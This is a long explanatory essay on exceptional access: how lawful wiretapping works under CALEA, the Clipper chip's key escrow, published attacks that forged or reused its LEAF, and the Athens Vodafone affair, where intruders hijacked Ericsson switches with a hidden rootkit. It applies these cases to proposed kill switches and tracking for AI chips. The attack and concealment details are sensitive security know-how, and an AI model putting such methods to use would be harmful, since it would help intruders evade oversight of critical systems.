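# Hijacked wiretap systems and what they imply for remote shutdown and tracking of AI chips

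## What exceptional access is and how a phone is lawfully tapped

Exceptional access is a way into a protected system, built in so that an authorised third party, usually the state, can use it without the user's help. The most familiar example is the wiretap function in a telephone exchange. Governments have required or promoted such functions since the early 1990s, and outsiders have repeatedly used or reached them, including in Athens in 2004–05 and in the recent Salt Typhoon intrusions into American carriers. Lawmakers and researchers now propose something similar for the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Some want location verification, which means any method of checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Others want a remote-disable mechanism, or kill switch, which lets a distant party stop a device or limit what it does. Both proposals raise the question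 of how often outsiders have used access built for an authorised party, and whether that record counts against remote shutdown and tracking of AI chips.

The phrase "exceptional access" comes from a 1996 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) adopted it to mean access outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction". For example, a detective listening to a phone call has exceptional access because the callers intend only each other to hear.

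The intended party of an access mechanism is the authority it exists to serve. A hijack occurs when anyone else uses the mechanism or the data it holds. For instance, Chinese agents who broke into Google spied on the company's database of surveillance targets. Abelson and colleagues presume that they did it for counter-intelligence, since a spy service would want to know which of its people the other side is watching. A bypass occurs when the person or organisation that the mechanism targets escapes it. A suspect who encrypts his own calls has bypassed the tap, because the police receive the calls but can't understand them.

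Hijacks and bypasses are easy to confuse, but the difference matters a good deal for chips. A kill switch may let an enemy turn off a data centre if hijacks are common. If bypasses are the common problem, the switch is useless against the smugglers it was meant to stop and costs everyone else money, but it doesn't make them less safe.

### From court order to wireroom

In the United States, investigators need a judge's approval for a wiretap in a criminal case. Susan Landau's *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* (2005) summarises the requirements, which come from Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit an indictable offence, that the tap will intercept communications about the offence, and that the line is connected with it. Ordinary investigation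 must also have failed, or appear unlikely to succeed or too dangerous. A separate court handles foreign-intelligence taps and considers whether the target is a foreign power or its agent.

The agency then takes the order to the carrier. An officer could once start a tap by attaching wires to terminal posts, and staff from both the carrier and the police had to be at the exchange. Today, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), the carrier sets up every tap in its network remotely from one central location. An employee uses a management system to enter the target's number, the kind of surveillance the order allows, and the agency that should receive the results. The order may cover the conversation or only the numbers of outgoing and incoming calls.

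The management system passes the instruction to the switch, the specialised computer that connects calls. A modern switch represents a call as table entries that pair an incoming line with an outgoing one, so software can tap the call. When a call involves the target's number, the switch sends a copy of the sound down another channel, without interrupting the conversation or causing a click on the line.

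The carrier sends the duplicate in a standard form. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, divides the handover to the police into three logically separate channels. HI1 carries administrative messages, HI2 carries data about the call, and HI3 carries the conversation. The police receive these through a wireroom, a computer system that decodes, records and plays back what arrives. The carrier may connect to the wireroom over a leased circuit, a virtual private network or an ordinary dial-up call. Equipping a wireroom costs an agency from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million.

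The list of wiretap targets may be more valuable to a spy than the calls themselves. It is stored mainly in the carrier's systems. In 3GPP's design, the carrier manages its taps through an administration function inside its own domain, and the switch also has to hold the targets' numbers so that it can match them. The carrier's designated staff can read the list, and in some cases a contractor can too. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that some carriers hire a private "trusted third party" to manage the intercept function and keep its records. Each police agency has only its own orders on file, and the mobile standard requires strict separation when several agencies are watching one person. But the carrier's system can hold the targets of local police, federal agents and counter-intelligence together, so an intruder with an administrator's log-in might see more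 there than any single agency does.

### What CALEA requires, and why the carrier holds the controls

In the United States this machinery is largely the product of one statute, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could refuse to assist with a wiretap, and Congress promptly changed the law to require some help. But no court had settled whether a company must also design its network so that tapping stayed possible, as the House Judiciary Committee noted in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). The question hardly arose while a local monopoly ran the lines and the network had obvious places to listen in, but that changed when the Bell system broke up and mobile phones, call forwarding and speed dialling arrived.

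The FBI asked for a design mandate in 1992 but found no sponsor in Congress. Its case was weak. Bureau officials had told *The Washington Post*, as Landau recounts, that they had not yet botched an investigation for lack of a wiretap. When a public-interest group sued for the evidence, the bureau released a four-page list of cases with all the information blacked out. In 1994 the FBI reported 183 instances in which police at some level of government had run into technical problems, 54 of them because mobile networks had too few ports for taps. The survey was informal and its details stayed secret, so it proves little on its own. But the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had interviewed phone companies and switch makers and also found real obstacles. When asked whether the police would soon lose much of their ability to tap, the telephone industry's chief spokesman said this was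 probably true for a number of new services.

CALEA, which the U.S. Code sets out under *Assistance capability requirements*, obliges a carrier to be able to do four things:

- isolate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's, so that the government can intercept them;
- isolate the data about who called whom;
- deliver both in a form that the police can carry to premises of their own;
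- do this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's traffic and the secrecy of the tap itself.

The act gave the police no new power to listen. It also does not require a carrier to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information to undo it, so Congress knowingly left customers a way around wiretaps. Prepaid calling cards and prepaid mobile phones are cheaper ways around them, and officials surveyed by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General named these as the top two threats to their surveillance. The act also exempted "information services", which then included internet providers. In August 2005, however, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, extended the act's duties to broadband access and to internet telephony that connects with the ordinary phone network.

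*National Security on the Line* (Landau 2006) calls CALEA a sharp break with earlier wiretap law. That seems right, because the older statutes governed the person doing the tapping, while CALEA governed how a telephone network had to work for all its customers, whether or not a court had named any of them. It is less clear who decided the details. The act forbids the police to dictate any specific design, yet by Landau's account the FBI claimed the right to set requirements without consultation, and the FCC and the courts mostly backed it. The FBI, however, complained to the inspector general that the law let industry decide what the police needed.

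Under the U.S. Code's section on *Systems security and integrity*, a wiretap inside a carrier's switching premises requires both a court order or other lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The House Judiciary Committee listed this among the bill's privacy protections and explained that no government agency may switch on such a tap remotely. There was reason for caution, since the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover had tapped dissidents, congressional staff and Supreme Court justices. The *Purpose* section of the Code of Federal Regulations' CALEA rules, as in force in early 2026, also requires the carrier's own authorisation.

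This arrangement puts a carrier employee between the police and the network, which is a sensible defence against police who overstep their authority. It does much less against an intruder who is already inside the carrier's computers. The employee sets up a tap by logging in and entering commands, and anyone who steals the log-in may be able to do the same. Because taps are set up centrally instead of at each exchange, one intrusion could in principle reach phones all over the network.

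### How the function came to ship worldwide

Most carriers buy their switches, so CALEA also requires manufacturers to make the necessary functions available to carriers at a reasonable charge. It treats a manufacturer that follows a published industry standard as having complied. It made sense for manufacturers to write the intercept software once and sell it with the product.

The federal government paid for much of this. The FBI signed nationwide software licence deals with equipment makers instead of reimbursing carriers one by one. These makers, including Nortel, Lucent, Motorola, Siemens and AG Communications, together accounted for over 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment lines. Between 1998 and 2003 the FBI agreed to pay roughly $400 million for the licences, and it spent another $50 million on software that delivers taps over dial-up lines. The Justice Department's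 Office of the Inspector General, which reported these sums, could not tell from the FBI's figures whether the prices were reasonable.

Carriers that had licensed the intercept software still had to activate it before they could use it for a tap. After ten years, the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches had it running, compared with about 90 per cent of the mobile switches installed since 1995. The estimate was shaky because carriers did not have to report activation.

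Landau gives two reasons why requirements like CALEA's spread outside the United States: the FBI pressed other governments to pass similar laws, and the American market was too important for the rest of the world to ignore its standards. These can only be part of the explanation, because European governments wanted much the same thing at about the same time. The Council of the European Union adopted its resolution on lawful interception on 17 January 1995, less than three months after CALEA became law. ETSI (2012), the European telecommunications standards institute, cites that resolution as the source of member states' obligation to provide interception facilities, and has based its own equipment specifications on it.

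American and European requirements were then brought together at 3GPP. *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), a summary of the US statute by the American standards committee TR45, was presented to 3GPP in April 2002, and 3GPP's handover standard of that year includes an annex on lawful interception in the United States. The interception that police in many countries had demanded was now part of a common specification. A manufacturer that sells in several countries has little reason to build a switch without it, so a carrier's exchanges may contain the interception code even if its own police haven't asked for it.

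### Keys, signatures and firmware

A wiretap of this kind captures intelligible speech only if the call crosses the network unencrypted or the carrier can decrypt it. An encryption key is a number that a program uses to scramble or unscramble a message. In a symmetric system, one secret key does both, so both ends need a copy. In a public-key system, keys come in pairs. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. Programs often combine the two methods by scrambling the message with a symmetric key, scrambling that key with the recipient's public key, and sending the two together.

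Key escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds copies of users' decryption keys for release under legal authority. In the version that Abelson and colleagues describe, the sender's program also encrypts a copy of the symmetric key with an escrow agent's public key. The agent's private key can open every message escrowed this way, including old ones, so a single theft exposes them all. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that the CALEA bill did not address key escrow or the Clipper chip, the device the government was then using to try to introduce escrow.

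Signing uses a pair of keys for a different purpose. The maker of a device marks software or a command with the private key, and the device checks the mark with the public key before accepting it. This matters most for firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip and that its maker can usually update after the sale. A manufacturer can use a signed update to change how a chip behaves on another continent. Anyone who steals the key and finds a way to deliver an update can do the same, because the device will accept the thief's signature as the maker's. Stuxnet and Duqu 2, two well-known pieces of malicious software, relied on signing keys stolen from legitimate companies. The owner of a stolen key has to replace it, and Abelson and colleagues warn that security repairs to hardware already in use are expensive and often infeasible.

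## The Clipper chip, 1993–1996: government-held keys and the flaw that let users evade them

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own cipher for unclassified information, which made the calls practically impossible to tap. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried criminals would buy the box. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up plans for a different encryption system with a way in for wiretappers. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the DES models, and in return the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the replacements, which sold for over $1,000 each.

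Work on the chip inside the replacement probably began before the worry about AT&T arose. John Podesta, a White House aide, told a privacy group in July 1993 that the contract for the chip's logic design dated from late 1991. AT&T's plans may therefore explain the hurry more than the design.

Clinton's officials saw three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They could do nothing and let encryption defeat wiretaps, back weak encryption that would leave honest users exposed too, or back strong encryption with escrowed keys. They chose the third, and the White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993.

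No law stopped Americans from encrypting their calls however they liked, so the government's leverage came from export rules. Encryption counted as a munition, so selling it abroad, or even offering free encryption software for download, required a State Department licence. This kept most manufacturers from building strong encryption into their products at all. Clipper devices were easier to export. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) promised case-by-case licences for American companies that wanted to use them overseas, and by 1994 the government allowed exports to most buyers after an initial review.

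The scheme was voluntary, even for federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, received 320 comments on it, and nearly all of those from industry and individuals were hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 320, so the count overstates how spontaneous the opposition was. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) adopted the design anyway, at an estimated cost of $14 million to set up the escrow system and $16 million a year to run it.

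Some objectors had asked why a criminal would buy a phone that the police could decrypt. Podesta had already conceded that people intent on thwarting wiretaps would buy something else, or encrypt their calls twice. The administration was betting that most people, presumably including careless criminals, would choose Clipper because it was convenient.

### How the police were to get a key

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, which allowed nearly 17 million times as many possible keys as the 56-bit key in DES. The NSA kept the algorithm secret, partly because anyone who knew it could have built a product that used the cipher without escrow. Manufacturers could get Skipjack only inside tamper-resistant chips programmed by Mykotronx, a California company. The government let a few outside cryptographers examine the algorithm, and they reported no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor.

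Mykotronx wrote three numbers into each chip: a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit unit key unique to that chip, and an 80-bit family key shared by every chip. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key and encrypted the call with it rather than with the stored keys.

The sending chip then made the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, a 128-bit block that had to travel with the call. It contained:

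- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted under the unit key (80 bits);
- a checksum, which is a short number calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect tampering (16 bits).

The chip encrypted all of this again under the family key. If E(k, x) means x encrypted under the key k, and the bars mean that one item follows another, then:

LEAF = E(family key, serial number | E(unit key, session key) | checksum)

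The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a LEAF that passed its check. This requirement was intended to force users to send the copy of the key meant for the police.

*Key Escrowing Today* (1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes how police would decrypt a call. Denning was one of the official outside reviewers, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. With a court order and a tap in place, an agent would pass the encrypted call through a special computer, the Decrypt Processor, which would use the family key to open the LEAF and read the serial number. The agent would then send this number to two escrow agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury, and certify that the wiretap was lawful. Each agency held one 80-bit share of the unit key.

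The Decrypt Processor combined the shares into the unit key by exclusive-or, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For instance, 1011 and 0110 combine to give 1101. If one share is random, neither share alone reveals anything about the key. The unit key decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call. Both directions of the call used the same session key, so one party's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides.

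In 1994 much of this happened by hand. The agencies kept the encrypted shares on floppy disks in safes with two combinations, and pairs of officers carried copies to the police. The final system was meant to send the shares electronically, so that agents could decrypt a call within two hours of presenting their certification.

### Blaze's experiments

Blaze and his colleague Steven Bellovin posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, and the agency liked it enough to invite Blaze to its headquarters. He returned with prototypes of a new escrow device, a laptop card that encrypted email and files. It contained Capstone, a more elaborate relative of the Clipper chip with the same escrow function. The NSA agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

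In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) examined what stopped someone from using Skipjack without giving the police a working LEAF. This was a narrower question than whether the government deserved to hold the keys, which most critics were asking at the time. He ran a series of simple tests, feeding the card various LEAFs through its normal interface and noting which ones it accepted, without attacking the cipher or opening the chip.

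The card rejected any LEAF in which Blaze had flipped a single bit. It also rejected a LEAF from an earlier session key, and one paired with the wrong initialization vector, a 64-bit starting value that the chips exchanged along with the LEAF. A receiving chip doesn't know the sender's unit key, so it can't tell whether the encrypted session key inside a LEAF is the right one. Blaze concluded that the chip relied entirely on the checksum to validate a LEAF, and that it calculated the checksum from the session key, the initialization vector and the other contents of the LEAF.

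A cheating user could find a LEAF that passed the checksum test by trying random 128-bit strings. He could not copy a valid checksum from one LEAF into another, because the checksum had no separate place in the encrypted block. Changing the starting value altered bits throughout the block. When a chip decrypted a random string with the family key, the result was effectively random too, including the 16 bits in the checksum's position. Those bits had 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, and only one was right for a given session key, starting value and LEAF contents, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass. The user didn't need to know the family key, because he could test each guess on his own card.

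The receiving chip accepted a LEAF forged this way, but the forgery was useless to the police. Decrypting it with the family key would yield a valid checksum, a random serial number, and a random string in place of the session key.

Each guess took Blaze's equipment about 38 milliseconds, so the average search lasted about 42 minutes. That was too slow for a telephone call, but tolerable for email and no real inconvenience for stored files. He built an encrypted file store that ran the search in the background and otherwise behaved like an approved version. He calculated that 60 cards sharing the work would find a forgery in under 45 seconds. Ken Shirriff had suggested in an online post that January that the checksum might be guessable, and Blaze credits him with the idea.

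If both parties wanted to cheat, they did not need to guess a LEAF. The sender could leave it out, and the receiver could generate one on their own chip and feed it back into that chip. The two chips would have different starting values, but in some encryption modes this garbled only the beginning of the message, so the sender put a dummy block there. This method was fast, but people who could arrange it in advance could also have agreed to use another cipher. The guessing attack was more damaging to the government because it worked even when the receiver was honest and had done nothing to help.

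All of these methods were bypasses that let users keep the NSA's strong cipher while shutting out the police. None of them helped an eavesdropper read anyone's messages. Blaze remarked that the methods made the system somewhat safer for users, since a useless LEAF can't be used against anybody.

### The replies from NIST and AT&T

Someone passed a draft to *The New York Times*, which put the story on its front page. NIST replied with a short statement on 2 June 1994 and a technical fact sheet on 15 June, both of which Ferguson (1994) reposted as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. NIST accepted Blaze's finding and said that the designers had known about the weakness all along. By its account, industry had disliked having any checksum, because an error in the LEAF on a noisy line could stop a call from working, and had agreed to one only if the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took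 80 bits and the serial number took 32, up from 25 so that several manufacturers could make chips, which left 16 for the checksum.

NIST argued that this was enough for telephones, that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would pick an easier method, and that users' privacy was unaffected. The last point was correct. NIST's description of the attack as requiring "substantial time and trouble" is less convincing, at least for email, because a computer could do the work unattended in roughly the length of a lunch break.

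AT&T's spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch (1994) that the flaw concerned the laptop card and did not affect the company's telephone, because a Clipper user could not access the LEAF. Denning and Smid agreed. The phone had no external connection for testing guesses, and it timed out if a valid LEAF did not arrive promptly. These features were a good defense against Blaze's search, but they belonged to the phone and not to the chip, whose checksum was no longer than the laptop card's.

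The NSA planned a counter for the cards that would pause or lock the device after too many faulty LEAFs. Blaze thought such a counter would be difficult to engineer reliably. An outsider who could inject noise into the line might also have used it to lock out an honest user. A longer checksum was a better repair, but enlarging the LEAF would have meant re-engineering much of the system. Blaze suggested fitting a 32-bit checksum into the existing space by including only 64 bits of the encrypted session key. The police would find the other 16 bits by trial and error, which he thought would take a few seconds.

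### Frankel and Yung's attacks

Yair Frankel and Moti Yung found problems that a longer checksum would not have solved. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995) describes their experiments on two MYK-78T chips, the model in AT&T's phone, which they mounted on a board built at the laboratories of the telephone company GTE. Their method, which they called squeezing, was to send a message with somebody else's LEAF.

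Suppose Alice has an encrypted conversation with a criminal. He now has her LEAF, the starting value that came with it and their shared session key. He wants to reuse all three in a different conversation, but a Clipper chip always chose its own starting value when encrypting. Frankel and Yung got around this by running the chip in decryption mode, where it would accept Alice's starting value and LEAF, and feeding it a message of all zeros. With the encryption method these chips used, the chip then output the raw stream of bits that it would normally combine with a message. They combined that stream with their own text by exclusive-or, which produced a properly encrypted message carrying Alice's LEAF.

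The police could still read such a message, since the LEAF contained the real session key. But the serial number would be Alice's, so they would have to take her unit key out of escrow, which would let them decrypt her other calls too. The criminal might also frame her, or a defendant might point to a LEAF as a false alibi. Frankel and Yung imagined a gang running a premium-rate phone line to collect LEAFs from the public. The attack was harder when the two phones negotiated the session key jointly, as AT&T's did, because the criminal could not dictate the key for his second conversation without an accomplice at the other end.

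In a variant called self-squeezing, both parties cheat. They agree on a session key and derive a second key from it. Each sends a LEAF made for the second key, and each replaces the LEAF they receive with one for the real session key before asking the chip to decrypt. The police see a well-formed LEAF with a genuine serial number and a valid-looking session key, but the key is wrong and the call decrypts to noise. The method involves no failed guesses, so neither a bigger checksum nor a counter would have caught it. For email, it is less alarming than Blaze's search because it needs two willing parties, but for telephones it is more alarming because it works in real time.

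They also argued that the counter would let an attacker switch off a device by flooding it with bad LEAFs, which would make Clipper unsuitable wherever a line had to stay open. The counter was meant to stop users from evading the police, but it would have given outsiders the closest thing to a kill switch in the Clipper research.

### What an intruder could have stolen

The system could also have been hijacked, mainly through the escrowed keys. A spy with the family key and both shares of a chip's unit key could have read every call the chip encrypted, including calls recorded years earlier, because the unit key was fixed for the life of the chip. One industry group raised this problem when NIST asked for comments. NIST answered that the first chips had no technical protection against it but that later designs could include some.

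Splitting the keys was a defence because a thief who robbed only one agency would get nothing useful. Denning and Smid list many others, including tamper-evident packaging, audit logs and a rule that the escrow agencies never held the family key. They say the aim was to make the risk of unauthorised access negligible, but they expressly decline to assess whether the safeguards would achieve this. The shares also had to be brought together, first in the vault where Mykotronx programmed the chips and again in the Decrypt Processor at the police's end. Electronic delivery would have been faster than couriers, but it would also have given remote intruders a target.

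The family key was easier to obtain, because every chip contained a copy and the police had it too. Podesta said that no one could use it to read a call. This was true of the family key alone, because the session key was also encrypted under the unit key. But a thief could have used the family key to read serial numbers and learn which devices were talking to each other. According to Denning and Smid, someone who also had the Skipjack algorithm and the method for making LEAFs could build phones that had no escrow but worked with legitimate ones in real time. This bypass would have been much more convenient than Blaze's. NIST cited estimates that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to break into the chip. That cost might deter a drug gang, but it is small for a foreign intelligence service.

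Nobody learned how well these defences would have worked, although Nvidia has since cited Clipper in its case against kill switches in AI chips. As of Denning and Smid's account in September 1994, the agencies had not released any operational key shares. AT&T was the only company to bring out a full product. It had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its encryption units by early 1996, according to the National Research Council, and only two of the four models contained the Clipper chip. The main customers for the Clipper-only model were government agencies, so the government was largely escrowing its own keys. No theft from the system is known, but it was so small that this is weak evidence that a large one would have been safe.

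### From Clipper to "key recovery"

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his paper, partly because of the danger to the key databases and partly because of cost. Clipper required special hardware at a time when software was becoming able to encrypt for almost nothing. In an April 1993 summary, which psl (1993) circulated in *They've decided that we should just trust them*, Denning put the chip's price at about $30 in bulk, before anyone had built a phone around it.

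The government tried again with other designs under the name "key recovery". Some relied on private companies to hold the keys, and some could run in software. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, concluded that all such schemes were inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than encryption without a recovery feature.

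They started from what the government wanted, which was secret access to the keys for both communications and stored files, at any hour and within two hours of a request. Someone would therefore have to keep the means of decryption ready for years. Ordinary systems can destroy a call's key when the call ends, so that nobody can steal it later. Key recovery gives up that protection, known as forward secrecy, and gathers the keys in places that criminals and spies would want to attack and where staff could abuse their access. Splitting each key among several agents would reduce the danger but at least double the agents' costs, and the system that quickly reassembled the parts for the police would be a new weak point.

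The 1997 report was especially pessimistic about scale. The United States alone had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and a recovery agent would have to decide quickly whether a request from any of them was genuine. A thief who stole one officer's signature key might forge requests for many other people's keys. The experts wrote that building a secure system of this size was beyond "the experience and current competency of the field".

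Much of this reasoning was about systems that did not yet exist. As evidence, the report cited the failures researchers had found in Clipper's standard, and argued that if the NSA could make such mistakes, others would too. That is a fair point about how hard escrow is to design, but it supports the warning about stolen keys only indirectly, because the published attacks on Clipper let users evade or misdirect the police, and none let an outsider listen in.

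The government gave up on Clipper by the end of the decade. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and new export rules let mass-market products use strong encryption without a special licence. Encryption was slow to cause the feared loss of wiretaps. Blaze notes that investigators ran into encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the official American count for 2010, and that it did not stop them from recovering the evidence in any of the six.

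## Athens, 2004–2005: how intruders ran Vodafone's wiretap software

Clipper had too few users to show what outsiders would do with access built for the police, but a case in Greece ten years later was a better test. For about seven months from August 2004, intruders used the wiretap function in the exchanges of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. This was a hijack, whereas most of the published attacks on Clipper were bypasses.

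Most of the technical detail comes from *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis. They used a freedom of information request to get hundreds of pages of testimony from a Greek parliamentary inquiry, and added other records and interviews. They could explain fairly completely how the taps worked, but not who set them up or how the intruders first got into the exchanges.

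### The two halves of the wiretap system

Vodafone's exchanges used AXE switches made by Ericsson, the Swedish equipment company. Ericsson had divided the wiretap function between two programs. The remote-control equipment subsystem, or RES, was part of the exchange's own software. When a tapped phone made a call, the RES copied the conversation and sent the copy down a line to the police. A carrier's staff entered each court-ordered tap in the interception management system, or IMS, which recorded the request and passed it to the RES. Ericsson sold the IMS as an optional extra.

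The IMS kept a list of the taps that someone had requested, and the RES kept a list of the taps that were running. Since only the IMS was supposed to start a tap, every number on the RES list should also have been on the IMS list. If the IMS lists numbers A and B while the RES is copying A, B and C, nobody entered a request for C, so somebody has probably started that tap illegally. A carrier can run this check without knowing how the intruder got in. But if an intruder steals an employee's log-in and enters C through the IMS, C will appear on both lists, and the carrier could detect the illegal tap only by comparing the lists with the court orders.

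Vodafone had no second list to compare, because it had never bought the IMS, the program for managing taps. It had little reason to buy it, since the presidential decree that laid down procedures for lawful interception in Greece took effect only on 10 March 2005, after the taps had ended. But in early 2003 Vodafone's technicians upgraded the switches to a new release of Ericsson's software that included the RES, which enabled the exchanges to copy calls.

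The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) adds that Vodafone had not paid for the digital key that activated the intercept system either. In practice, the key was a commercial lock that could keep a customer from using a feature it hadn't paid for but did not stop intruders who could rewrite the exchange's software.

Vodafone and Ericsson later disagreed about whether Vodafone knew it had the intercept software. Bill Zikou, the head of Ericsson in Greece, told parliament that Vodafone had known about the software and was responsible for protecting it, according to Fierce Wireless' *Vodafone, Ericsson clash over Greek wiretap issue*. Vodafone replied that nobody had informed it. The surviving paperwork supports Ericsson's account, since Prevelakis and Spinellis cite a letter accompanying the upgrade that mentioned the RES. But a letter about a software release is easy to overlook, and without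 the IMS the staff had no screen on which the new function would have appeared.

### Patching a running exchange

Mobile phones of the time encrypted a call only between the handset and the nearest base station. The call then crossed the operator's core network unencrypted, so the exchange was the best place to listen. Working there was difficult because the intruders had to install software, return periodically to change its list of targets, and hide this from the people who maintained the switches every day.

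The AXE's design helped the intruders because it let engineers change the software while the switch was running, without dropping calls. Ericsson designed the switch to run for decades without stopping, since a restart would cut off calls and block emergency services. The release that Vodafone used had about 1,760 blocks of code, each with a small spare area for corrections. Suppose a block contains the instruction "if X, do Y", and an engineer wants the switch to do Z instead. She writes Z into the spare area and replaces the old instruction with "if X, go to the spare area".

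The intruders used this ordinary repair method to alter 29 blocks. They installed their code in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004. They loaded the first target numbers between 9 and 11 August, just before the Olympic Games opened in Athens on 13 August. In late October they added a fourth exchange but never used it to monitor anyone.

The rogue code started taps by calling the RES directly. The intruders kept the tapped numbers in two areas of memory that the rest of the switch had no record of, whereas Ericsson's full product would have entered them in an official register within the exchange.

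They also altered tools that might have exposed them. The altered command for listing the switch's active blocks apparently left out those connected with interception. Before installing a patch, technicians normally check the existing code by printing its checksums and comparing them with the expected values. Nobody knows why these checks failed to reveal the changes. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had also altered the printing command so that it reported the old values.

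The intruders built a back door so they could return. ADAE, the Greek authority for communications privacy, found that they had modified the part of the exchange that reads an administrator's typed commands. If someone typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange turned off its transaction log, turned off the alarm that should have reported this, and accepted wiretap commands. The intruders also gave themselves a new user name and password.

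This software was a rootkit, a program that changes an operating system and hides the change. Others had found rootkits on ordinary computers, but Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier case on a special-purpose machine such as a telephone switch. The program was equivalent to about 6,500 lines of PLEX, a language few people outside the telephone industry had any reason to learn.

### Where the calls went

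The intruders used 14 prepaid mobile phones in place of a wireroom. Investigators came to call them shadow phones. The intruders registered the first five in early June 2004 and the other nine on 4 August. When the prime minister made or received a call, the exchange connected an extra, silent line to one of these phones, just as it would have connected one to the police. It also texted details of the call, including location, to that phone.

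The intruders tapped the phones of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, Greece's European commissioner, and senior officials in several ministries and the navy. They also tapped journalists, peace activists, members of civil rights and anti-globalisation groups, Arab businessmen, and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the total at 106 users.

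How much the tappers heard is unclear. The exchange's records show who called whom, when and for how long, but they contain no audio, and nobody has found a recording. Because recording the calls would have been easy, most accounts assume the tappers did it.

### The update that went wrong

The intruders exposed themselves by accident when they updated their software on the evening of 24 January 2005. The fourth exchange, where they were setting up two test numbers, began to log errors, and text messages from another operator's customers stopped arriving. The undelivered messages triggered an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault.

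Ericsson's engineers started with the dumps, the complete copies of its programs and data that each exchange makes at regular intervals. They found the two hidden areas of memory, which still held the target numbers. Then they found the rogue code in the binary form that a processor runs, and reconstructed roughly what the intruders had written. They used older dumps to date the taps and recover details of the intercepted calls.

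These copies were the only important record the intruders had failed to alter, but they might not have been enough on their own. On 11 February a routine upgrade destroyed the rogue code in one of the exchanges, before anyone at Vodafone knew it was there. If the text messages had gone through in January, other upgrades might have erased the rest of the code unnoticed.

Ericsson warned Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated the code on 7 March, and the next day Giorgos Koronias, the chief executive of Vodafone Greece, ordered them to remove it. He later said the company had to react immediately. On 10 March he took the list of numbers to the prime minister's office and the minister of public order. He did not go directly to the police or to ADAE, which had existed only since 2003. The public heard nothing until a press conference on 2 February 2006.

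### The evidence that investigators lost

Removing the code stopped the taps but probably spoiled the best chance of catching the tappers. While the software was running, police could have traced the shadow phones through the network and tried to find whoever was holding them. The tappers seem not to have realised that their January mistake had alerted anyone. They bought more credit for the phones on 27 January and 18 February, and on the second date they used some of the phones in an Athens restaurant.

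Prevelakis and Spinellis write that the deactivation on 7 March almost certainly tipped the conspirators off. But the timeline printed with their article shows the shadow phones making no further calls from 4 March, the day Ericsson reported its findings. The three-day gap may be a coincidence, or somebody with inside knowledge may have warned the tappers before the deactivation.

Other evidence was lost through routine upgrades and record disposal. In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchange management system. This erased the access logs, and the company had kept no backups, against its own policy. At about the same time, it destroyed the visitors' book covering the January update because the six-month retention period had expired. The book could have been especially useful because, according to a state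 report, the last person to access the exchange before the messages failed had been given a visitor's badge. It might have contained a name, although a careful intruder is unlikely to have signed his own.

Vodafone's haste was only one reason investigators lacked evidence. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days to leave room for billing data, so any trace of the August 2004 installation was gone long before the investigation began. The police did not seize the equipment, apparently for fear of disrupting the phone network. Instead, they interviewed employees and relied on what Vodafone gave them.

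### An access function that nobody was watching

The case suggests that an intruder can use a system's access function unseen if nobody else uses it and nobody is responsible for monitoring it. Vodafone's staff had no reason to think about wiretaps because, as far as the company was concerned, it didn't do any. A tap should have stood out, but it consisted of a few hidden entries in a part of the exchange that nobody had occasion to open.

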